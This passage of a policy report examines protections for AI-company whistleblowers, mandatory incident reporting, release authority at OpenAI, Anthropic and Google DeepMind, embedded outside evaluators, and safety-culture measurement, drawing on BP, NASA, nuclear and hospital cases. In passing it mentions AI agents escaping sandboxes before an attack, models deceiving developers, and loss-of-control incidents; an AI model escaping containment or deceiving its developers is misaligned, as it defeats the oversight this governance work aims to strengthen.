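The EU Whistleblower Directive covers many more people than SB 53. The EU appendix to OpenAI's policy lists job applicants, former employees, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and people who help someone report. People who report need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and they may go straight to an authority. A company must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If someone is penalized after reporting, the employer has to prove that the report wasn't the reason.

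The directive protects people who go to the press if they have already reported and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. It also protects them if they have reason to fear that an authority would expose them to retaliation or that someone would hide the evidence.

In November 2025 the European AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and their reports are encrypted. The office can reply with questions and updates through a secure inbox. For about the first eight months, people who used the tool had limited legal protection, because the EU's whistleblower directive didn't yet cover breaches of the AI Act in their own right.

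### What companies must report themselves

Governments also require AI companies themselves to report some problems. Under SB 53, a developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers of the most capable models in the EU must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the code of practice allows between two and 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm. Chinese rules require providers of generative AI to report unlawful content to the authorities, though the Future of Life Institute notes that this requirement isn't directly tied to catastrophic risk.

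Most near misses fall outside these duties. California's definition mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test. A company also can't report an incident that its staff never mention to the people who deal with regulators. But the duties help whistleblowers indirectly. A company that conceals an incident it had to report violates SB 53, so the act protects a covered employee who tells the attorney general.

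### Proposals in Washington

No general federal law protects people who report dangers from AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some support from both parties. It would protect people who report violations of federal law or failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*, it would also cover reports of security failures that could let others acquire emerging AI technology. The bill wasn't law when AIWI reviewed the field in January 2026. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

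Federal law protects people who report some kinds of financial wrongdoing, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, don't protect someone who reports to their company but not to the SEC. Employees who use only the internal channels that companies encourage can therefore have less protection.

Some federal politicians want to displace state AI laws altogether. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump has continued to seek to displace them, and in December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so SB 53 stands unless Congress or a court displaces it. If Congress displaced it without passing something like Grassley's bill, the evaluator would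 lose the only American law written for this situation.

### A legal but dangerous release

Suppose nobody deleted anything. The evaluator repeated ten of the failed runs with a longer time limit, and the model completed the attack in six of them. The executives decided that ten runs proved little and kept to the launch date, as their framework allows. The evaluator thinks criminals could use the model to shut down hospitals, but the release appears to be legal.

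The table shows whether each set of rules protects the evaluator for telling someone.

| Who hears about it | SB 53, in California | EU directive, in Europe | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | Yes, if it suggests a breach of the AI Act | Yes |
| California's attorney general | Yes, on the same condition | No | Yes |
| The European AI Office | No | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
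| A journalist | No | In limited circumstances | Not outside the EU |

In California, the evaluator needs reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger of the required kind, but doesn't need to show that the release is illegal. Six completed attacks might be enough, but the original time-outs probably weren't. The act also requires a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, so a court might decide that the danger didn't count if criminals directed the model closely.

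The evaluator is in a stronger legal position if the company publishes a system card claiming that the model can't carry out such attacks. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the evaluator could report a suspected violation. California's older whistleblower law also protects reports of illegal conduct, but it doesn't cover concerns about danger alone.

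European law protects people who report breaches of the law. The evaluator may still be protected for reporting a serious danger, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a release that ignores such a danger may be a breach. The evaluator doesn't have to be right, but must have had reasonable grounds to believe there was a breach.

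Employees in the United States have much less protection when they report a less dramatic danger. If a model makes a million users slightly more dependent on it, an employee can report this under OpenAI's policy, but SB 53 almost certainly won't apply. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that a law based on public health might not clearly cover risks from AI persuasion either.

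### Secrecy and the public interest

Companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential, since an account of how a model escaped its sandbox could help attackers as well as rivals. Executives also worry that staff who lose an argument will leak documents and call it whistleblowing. OpenAI treats leaks to the media and the unauthorised use of other communication channels as possible misconduct.

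But many of the dangers arise before the public can see a model, and much of what companies promise about safety is voluntary. If managers ignore a warning or abandon a promised test, an insider may be the only person who can tell anyone. In such cases secrecy also protects the company from embarrassment, and the company decides which documents are confidential.

Reporting to a regulator reduces this conflict, because the regulator can investigate without publishing the details. The evaluator could also describe the time-outs and the repeated runs without revealing anything about the model's design. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders ask independent experts questions without disclosing confidential information. This would help an evaluator who isn't yet sure there is a problem.

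The best argument for protecting some disclosures to the press is that regulators may be too slow, or lack the expertise, to act before a launch. The EU's rules seem a fair compromise, since people are normally expected to try an authority first, with exceptions for imminent danger. James Ball, who wrote Transformer's article and has worked with many whistleblowers, found that almost all of them had tried an official channel before approaching a journalist. If that is typical, a company that wants fewer leaks should start by improving its own channel.

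### How much staff use the channels

Outsiders know very little about how many people use these channels or what happens to those who do. The Future of Life Institute gave none of the nine developers credit for measuring how well their systems work. Anthropic has committed to monitoring compliance with its policy. During a review of its safety framework, it gave METR some information about how staff use its channel, but it hasn't committed to publishing such figures regularly. By comparison, a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, cited by AIWI, found that 54 per cent published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

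AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at over 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. This doesn't prove that reporting reduces fines, because better-run companies might simply encourage more reports and also break fewer laws. Companies may fear that a large number of reports would look bad, but the study suggests they shouldn't be embarrassed by one.

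AIWI has also examined six cases of publicly named whistleblowers. In all six, the person tried internal channels before going outside, and the company eventually made some change. One whistleblower had her manager's approval to publish research, but Google executives blocked publication and pushed her out. Her case later contributed to the creation of the company's responsible AI unit. Like Beri and Baker's sample, these cases leave out concerns that companies settled quietly.

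From January 2027, California's attorney general must produce an anonymized annual summary of the reports received from covered employees. The summary won't cover concerns that stay inside companies, but a company could publish those figures itself, since SB 53 already requires it to compile internal reports for its directors.

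## Who has the authority to stop a release

California requires large developers to brief their directors on staff reports, but the directors can delay a launch only if they have the authority to do so. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has studied many industrial disasters, thinks such powers shape behaviour long before anyone uses them. In *Organising for Safety: How Structure Creates Culture* (2019), he argues that reporting lines, budgets, pay and veto rights change what people do more reliably than appeals to values.

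### Structure and its limits

BP is one of Hopkins's main examples. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. BP had made site managers largely responsible for their own profits, and the engineers who understood explosions reported to those managers. A manager who needed to cut costs could overrule the engineers without anyone higher up hearing about it. Bonuses depended mostly on financial results, and the safety portion was based on injuries from accidents such as slips and falls, which reveal little about the risk of an explosion. In Hopkins's view, these managers did what the company paid them to do. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, BP set up a central safety division. Its staff worked alongside the business units but reported to their own chief, and they could intervene.

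AI companies make similar choices about who evaluators report to. An evaluator takes a risk by asking for a three-day rerun if the launch manager also decides their bonus. The same evaluator can ask for one as a routine part of the job if they report to a head of testing whose budget and pay don't depend on launch dates.

Hopkins relies mostly on companies that had disasters. He can show how a structure contributed to an explosion, but not how many companies with the same structure avoided one. Companies that already care about safety may also be the most likely to give safety engineers power, in which case culture creates structure too.

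The obvious reply to Hopkins is that people don't use their formal powers where dissent is unwelcome. Thiokol could have withheld its approval of Challenger's launch, but its managers gave way after half an hour. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

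A board can also use its authority and then have its decision reversed. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The dispute wasn't about a particular release, but later directors are presumably aware of how it ended.

The two views are compatible. Suppose a committee hears about half of the dangerous flaws that staff notice, and vetoes the release in one in five of those cases. It then stops one dangerous release in ten. Doubling either rate doubles the number it stops, and doubling both quadruples it. A company with a strong veto but staff who are afraid to report flaws could therefore stop many more dangerous releases by reducing that fear.

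### NASA's independent engineers

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in 2003 that the shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, budget and technical requirements, so its managers could relax a requirement that threatened their schedule. The board recommended that NASA headquarters directly fund a separate engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority would be able to waive technical requirements. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check independently that the shuttle was ready to launch. Such an authority, rather than the programme, would have decided whether to waive the O-ring launch constraint and whether to treat foam strikes as maintenance.

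NASA first made its chief engineer the technical authority, with named senior engineers responsible for particular kinds of system. It soon replaced this arrangement with one based in its field centres, where engineers, safety specialists and medical officers each had their own line of authority and received funding from outside the programmes. They could formally disagree with a programme manager and appeal as far as NASA's administrator, who made the final decision.

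An early test of the arrangement came in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching Discovery because foam might still come off part of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that a delay would increase schedule pressure on later flights. Scolese and O'Connor accepted his decision without appealing, and Discovery landed safely.

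The safe landing is weak evidence of who was right, but NASA handled the disagreement much better than it had in 1986. Griffin, who made the decision, received the objections in writing, and the public knew about them before the launch. Scolese and O'Connor had no veto, so the schedule could still influence the decision, but Griffin had to take responsibility for it openly.

### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

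The presidential commission that investigated the March 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island told the American nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Before the end of the year, nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every company running a commercial reactor joined.

INPO sends a team to inspect each plant roughly every two years, typically spending about two weeks on site. The team combines INPO staff with experienced people on loan from other plants. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work, interview staff, and compare what they see with best practice elsewhere. INPO then discusses the findings with the plant's executives and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public, but the industry's chief executives meet every year and learn how their plants compare.

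The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't close a plant or fine anyone, yet operators obey it. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that they did so because they feared another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Executives whose plants were rated poorly also had to face their peers. The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums. Operators also answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can read INPO's reports and shut a reactor down.

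INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a damning assessment to the owner's directors, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO's inspectors knew more about running a plant than the directors did, but the directors acted only after the regulator had closed it. More recently, insurers, credit rating agencies and courts have increasingly judged nuclear operators on how well they govern themselves, according to research that Kierans and colleagues cite. A company that ignores its inspectors may therefore face financial or legal consequences even if no accident follows.

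### Who decides at three AI companies

AI companies' safety frameworks leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from older high-risk industries. The median score for governance was 20 per cent, but a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 75 per cent. The scores cover published commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice.

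The table shows how three companies divide authority. It uses the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which the companies can revise.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who assess capabilities and safeguards | Safety and responsibility teams |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more review councils approve the response to a dangerous capability |
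| Who can overrule them | The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee | The board of directors | Not stated |
| Who sets the reviewers' pay | Not stated for the advisory group | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI's committee has the clearest formal power to stop a release. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, described them in a September report. Under these conditions, directors making decisions about safety and security must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that controls the business, can require safeguards or halt a release.

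The committee has apparently used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally requested a delay, and that on other occasions its requests for more data had delayed a model. He said there had been no pushback. His testimony is better evidence of the committee's authority than a clause in a framework, though outsiders don't know which models he meant or what worried the committee.

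But the committee is made up of part-time directors, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had its own staff, so it must depend heavily on the company to tell it when something is wrong. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about the agents' escapes before the attack on Hugging Face. Kolter was also the only nonprofit director who didn't sit on the business's board. The conditions required a second such director within a year, and OpenAI hadn't named one after ten months. Two new directors, who sit on both boards, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

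The conditions also require a compensation committee of independent directors, which partly separates executives from decisions about their pay. They don't specify who decides the bonuses of the Safety Advisory Group's members. If those members are executives whose pay rises with the company's revenue, they are in much the same position as BP's site managers.

The advisory group's role is also less secure than it looks. Not For Private Gain notes that the *Preparedness Framework* makes the group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards suffice. OpenAI's May 2026 compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, omits this responsibility, and that is the document California can enforce. But the newer document counts a risk as severe at a much lower level of harm than the older one does, about the same level as California's law.

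Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer a defined role in release decisions. Stelling and colleagues scored the company 75 per cent for having an executive risk officer, while the median company scored zero. Under the 2025 policy, the officer and the chief executive decide together whether a model's safeguards are adequate, then share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deployment. This gives the officer more power than an adviser would have. But Jared Kaplan, who held the post in 2025, is a co-founder, so much of his wealth presumably depends on Anthropic's success.

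The trust is Anthropic's attempt to put some power outside investors' control. Its trustees own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of the company's directors. They don't vote on releases, so they can stop one only by persuading the board or, much more slowly, by changing its members. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It's hard to say how independent the trust would be in a serious dispute, because shareholders might override the trustees.

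Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework lists three bodies that may approve the plan for a model with dangerous capabilities: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google. The framework joins them with "and/or", so readers, including the company's own evaluators, can't tell from it which bodies have to agree or what happens if they disagree.

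### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. The staff who run an activity manage its risks day to day. A risk or compliance team sets standards and challenges how those staff manage the risks. Internal auditors then check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board. For the auditors to be independent, the board rather than the chief executive should appoint them, approve their budget and set the chief auditor's pay.

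In an AI company, the evaluator and the launch manager are on the first line, and a team that reviews risks across the company is on the second. An internal auditor might check the logs of ten past releases for unexplained results and count how many appeared in the papers executives read, but wouldn't decide whether the time-outs mattered. If the logs contained 40 such results and six appeared in the papers, the directors would learn that their information was poor before it contributed to an accident.

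Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 frameworks they assessed a score of zero for internal audit. The second line can be fragile too. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. Even a team that survives a reorganisation may lose influence if it moves further from the people who decide, though outsiders can't tell whether that happened here.

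Internal auditors usually arrive after the release decision, may not understand the tests, and still work for the company. They are better at finding patterns across many releases than at helping an evaluator who has four days left before one.

### The White House accord and audit laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page accord that resembles the three lines but adds an outside reviewer. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies promise four layers: controls on their models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

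This could help an evaluator, because a director who receives reports from both the internal team and an outsider can compare them. But the accord is voluntary, names no common auditor or testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards among themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) quotes the president calling it "self-policing". Nuclear operators also police themselves, but a regulator can close their plants.

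The states have gone further. In 2026, Illinois adopted a law requiring outside audits of developers, which were previously voluntary. The law was less than a year old in December, so it could hardly have changed many release decisions yet. Audits also work best if the auditor can see internal records and the company has to respond to the findings. Otherwise, a company might pass by having the right committees on paper.

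California already makes developers publish their frameworks and can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. A lawsuit could cost much more. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

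### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work within a company and use some of its internal systems. Anthropic's chief executive proposed them in September 2026, and on 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". The agreements that followed differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
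|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Quality of the company's alignment tests |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; contact with others involves OpenAI | Researchers who can provide context |
| Publication | No company veto, but narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions | One report, on released models only, with redactions |

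CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. By 5 November METR had published reviews of the sections on misalignment and automated research in Anthropic's August risk report.

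Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison flatters the arrangement, because bank inspectors work for an authority that can penalise the bank, and the bank can't ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

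Commercial ties can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from a group of evaluators who argued against such ties. An evaluator that hopes to sell the company other services has a reason to keep it happy, even if nobody says so.

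On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. METR would study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire would examine how its models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

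Apollo can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours, but an employee who mentions a doubt over lunch may still wonder who will hear about it, especially after the October dismissals.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That would be the most useful subject for anyone who wants to know how OpenAI decides on a release. An evaluator could establish that a test is poor without learning whether executives had known this and launched anyway.

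Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's, that OpenAI decides on any request for more, and that Transluce can publish nothing about models that exist only inside the company. But Transluce will accept no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also complain to the committee directly. The committee will therefore have at least one source of information that company managers haven't edited, which partly makes up for having no known staff.

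The published terms don't let an embedded evaluator at either company hold back a model. Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI was due to start in early December 2026, so its report couldn't affect any release before the new year. The two intend to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to share information on how test results inform its release decisions.

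## What measuring and changing safety culture has achieved

An embedded evaluator can check whether a test is sound, but will find it harder to tell whether the people who run it would report a fault. The usual way to find out is a safety climate survey, in which employees mark how far they agree with each statement in a list. The *Survey on safety culture* from Prevent, a Swedish workplace safety organisation, includes "I have enough time to work safely" and "I can point out failures in safety without risking negative consequences". An analyst then averages the answers for each team or site and compares them with those from other sites or earlier years.

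### What survey scores predict

If these scores measure something real, groups with better scores should have fewer accidents. Christian and colleagues (2009) tested this by combining studies from many industries. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link. The correlation between a group's shared view of safety and its accidents and injuries was −0.39, so the scores could account for about 15 per cent of the differences in injuries. For an individual's own view, the correlation was only −0.14, which corresponds to about 2 per cent. A shared view is probably a better measure of the workplace, because one person's answers also depend on mood and temperament.

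Safety climate scores were more strongly linked to how safely people worked than to injuries. Dahl and Kongsvik (2018), in *Safety climate and mindful safety practices in the oil and gas industry*, trace the evidence for a link with behaviour back three decades. But researchers often measure safe behaviour by asking the same employees who rated the climate, which is also a weakness of the research on humble leaders.

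The link with injuries also runs in both directions. Beus and colleagues (2010) separated studies that counted injuries before the survey from those that counted them after it. Past injuries predicted an organisation's climate score better than the score predicted future injuries, probably because people who have just seen a colleague hurt think less of the company's safety. They also found that some questionnaires exaggerated the link by including questions that weren't about climate. Employees' belief that management was committed to safety predicted injuries more reliably than anything else the surveys measured.

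An AI company that surveyed its staff in August 2026, just after the summer's break-ins, would therefore have measured their reactions to the break-ins as well as the culture. If the scores rose by the following spring, the company might credit its new training for a rise that came from the memory fading.

Both reviews mostly concern everyday injuries, which happen often enough to count. A survey that predicts cuts and falls may not predict an explosion or the release of a dangerous model. FAA's *Safety Culture Assessment Continuous Improvement in Aviation* acknowledges that organisations may not be equipped to establish clear links between their culture and safety outcomes.

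### Who answers the survey

The FAA has struggled to survey its own staff. It tried in late 2019, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022). In 2022 its safety office used a general questionnaire about organisational culture. Some employees found it long and couldn't see what it had to do with their work, and only 30 per cent replied. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) describes how the office then wrote more than 80 questions about safety but asked each person a random 20. People finished in under eight minutes on average, and the response rate rose to 37 per cent, compared with 70 per cent or more at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

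FAA officials concluded from the second survey that employees felt free to speak up without fear of retribution. They may be right, but frightened employees may not have responded. For example, if 37 per cent of staff respond and 80 per cent of respondents say they feel safe, the share of all staff who feel safe could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if no non-respondents do, to 93 per cent, if all of them do. If 70 per cent of staff respond, the range narrows to between 56 and 86 per cent.

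The National Academies committee valued surveys mainly because they start conversations. It quoted an earlier report that called survey scores "the least important aspect of culture assessment and change". If a survey shows that evaluators feel short of time, the company learns more by asking them which tests they rushed than by waiting to see whether next year's score improves.

### The survey and the blowout on Snorre A

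In 2003 researchers surveyed the safety culture on Snorre A, an oil and gas platform in the Norwegian North Sea, and got largely favourable results. On 28 November 2004 the crew was pulling tubing out of a damaged well when the movement sucked gas up from below. Gas rose around the platform until the sea appeared to boil. According to Lindberg, in *Blowout on Snorre A*, 216 people were on board, and helicopters evacuated most of them. About 35 stayed through the night and pumped heavy mud into the well, which stopped the gas the next morning when the mud tanks were almost empty.

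Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority wrote that only chance and favourable circumstances had prevented a major accident. It found that the operator, Statoil, and its drilling contractor had breached the regulations in 28 ways. People had failed to follow governing documents, misunderstood or skipped risk assessments, and worked without the required barriers in the well. Managers had not been involved enough. The earliest breach dated from more than a year before the blowout, so at least some of these problems began around the time of the survey.

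Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compared the survey with two investigations of the blowout to see whether the survey could have predicted their findings. The survey results differed so much from those findings that they would have been a poor warning. One reason may be that most of the failures happened in planning on land, which people on the platform did not see and could hardly have reported on. The authority traced 21 of the 28 breaches to that planning and seven to the platform. Similarly, a survey of evaluators might show that they feel free to speak, but not what executives do with their reports.

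The survey may have been partly right. Hindsight is a problem here, as it was with Challenger, because the investigators might have found many breaches on a platform where no accident had happened. A single case can also show only that a favourable survey is compatible with serious danger, not how often that happens.

The rescue shows how hard it is to define a good culture. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) blame the blowout on a culture of optimising business performance, and write that the crew broke several safety regulations when they restored the main power to fight it. A survey that treated obedience to rules as the main sign of safety would have scored the crew poorly for the decisions that saved the platform.

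*Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) argues that blaming an incident on "poor" culture may end the search for its causes too early. Norwegian investigation reports that used the phrase to describe widespread rule-breaking may have encouraged companies to focus on enforcing the rules. Enforcement does not address the cause when an evaluator skips a check because the team has no time for it.

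Interviews can reveal some of what questionnaires miss. Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, found differences between questionnaire answers and interviews at Norway's rail administration, and concluded that questionnaires alone were not enough. After the assessment, the administration put considerable effort into improvements, but a follow-up study in 2011 suggested that these efforts suffered from the same organisational weaknesses they were meant to correct.

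Some companies pay assessors to rate their safety culture on a maturity ladder, often with rungs based on Westrum's types. In *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022) reported that higher rungs were associated with worse outcomes. One possible reason is that units willing to admit their faults look worse to assessors, just as Edmondson's more open hospital units recorded more errors.

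### Rating AI companies from the outside

The Future of Life Institute thinks an AI company should have at least one anonymous survey in which 70 per cent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. It also wants to see no credible cases of retaliation over the past two years. Its summer 2026 index cites no such survey for any of the nine companies it grades, so outsiders have to judge culture from published documents and news reports.

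Stelling and colleagues scored 12 safety frameworks using only the documents themselves. The scores cover the tone set by leaders, attention to risk in daily work, and whether staff can speak up. On attention to risk in daily work, eight companies scored 10 per cent or less. Nvidia scored highest, with 75 per cent, because it promised to interview engineers about early signs of danger and to hold regular safety drills. xAI got 50 per cent after writing that it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

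On speaking up, Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent for anonymous reporting and other commitments. SaferAI, the organisation behind the scores, had helped G42 write its framework, which it disclosed. Some of the other scores look odd beside the institute's grades for governance and accountability, which partly depend on a company's record of handling concerns:

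| Company | Speak-up commitments, Stelling and colleagues | Governance grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | B |
| xAI | 75% | F |
| OpenAI | 25% | C |

The two assessments measure different things, and the governance grade also covers matters such as a company's legal structure. But the differences between them show that someone who read only the companies' frameworks could be misled into thinking xAI a much safer place than OpenAI to raise a concern. xAI's framework promised to protect whistleblowers, which earned it a high score, but the company has no public policy explaining how the protection works. OpenAI's framework didn't promise to prevent retaliation, but its separate whistleblowing policy does.

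The criteria of Stelling and colleagues also reward a company for having a process, even a badly designed one. Lawyers can improve a score by adding a paragraph, without changing anything between the evaluator who finds the time-outs and their manager. The EU's code of practice has a similar weakness. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include reminding workers of the whistleblower policy every year, which is easy to check but shows little about what happens to someone who uses it.

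News reports add evidence about behaviour, but only behaviour that becomes public. The Future of Life Institute found no record of retaliation, leaks or disputes over secrecy agreements at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Staff there may be content or too afraid to talk to a journalist. For Meta, the institute cited an arbitration ruling that forbids a former director from promoting her memoir, with fines of $50,000 for each breach. Companies in countries with a free press and active courts will tend to have more such incidents on record than companies elsewhere, whatever their culture.

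Even the public cases are hard to score. The institute noted that OpenAI had dismissed an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature, and that the company said the reason was sexual discrimination. For Google, it listed a whistleblower's claim of retaliation that a British tribunal later rejected. Its evidence predates OpenAI's October dismissals. The institute accepts that relying on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture.

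### Infections in intensive care

Measuring a culture is of limited use unless a company can improve it. The best-known success is a programme in 103 intensive care units in Michigan (Pronovost et al., 2006). Patients in intensive care often have a catheter in a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. The programme asked staff to do five things: wash their hands, cover the patient with sterile drapes and wear full protective clothing, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and remove catheters patients no longer needed.

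The programme also tried to change how people worked together. Each unit appointed a doctor and a nurse to lead the programme, staff learned about the science of safety, and nurses were allowed to stop a doctor who skipped a step. Hospitals saw their infection rates regularly. Over 18 months the average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use, and the typical unit reported none.

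This is much better evidence than a rise in survey scores, because infections kill people. But the study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show what would have happened without the programme. England's health service ran a programme modelled on Michigan's, called Matching Michigan, which groups of units joined at different times. Bion and colleagues (2013) reported that the infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48. However, the fall didn't speed up after staff were trained, and infections that patients had picked up before reaching intensive care fell at the same time. The researchers concluded that the improvement was probably part of a general downward trend.

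The English result doesn't show that the methods fail. Hospitals were already under heavy pressure to reduce infections, and many had probably adopted some of the five steps before the programme reached them. The infection data were also inconsistent. Dixon-Woods and colleagues (2012) watched staff collect the data and found that units looked for and counted infections in different ways. A unit that takes fewer blood samples will find fewer infections, even if its patients have just as many.

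A randomised trial gives a clearer answer. Marsteller and colleagues (2012) assigned 45 American intensive care units to start a programme like Michigan's either immediately or later:

| Units | Infections per 1,000 catheter days at the start | At the comparison | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started immediately | 4.48 | 1.33 | 70% |
| Still waiting | 2.71 | 2.16 | 20% |

Infections fell in both groups, which is consistent with a general trend, but fell much more in the units that had started the programme. Those units also began with a higher rate, so they had more room to improve, and some of their fall may have been a return to normal after a bad period. Even so, the trial is good evidence that the programme prevented infections.

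The Michigan results can't show how much of the fall in infections was due to culture, because the units adopted the clinical and cultural measures together. Chlorhexidine, for example, kills bacteria whether or not nurses feel able to challenge doctors. Dixon-Woods and colleagues (2011), a group that included Peter Pronovost, argued that the checklist alone didn't explain the programme's success. In their view, hospitals joined because others had, staff came to see infections as a failure they could prevent, and nobody wanted to be the unit with the worst figures. This account is plausible, but the group developed it after the programme had succeeded. To test it, researchers would have to give some units only the checklist and others the full programme.

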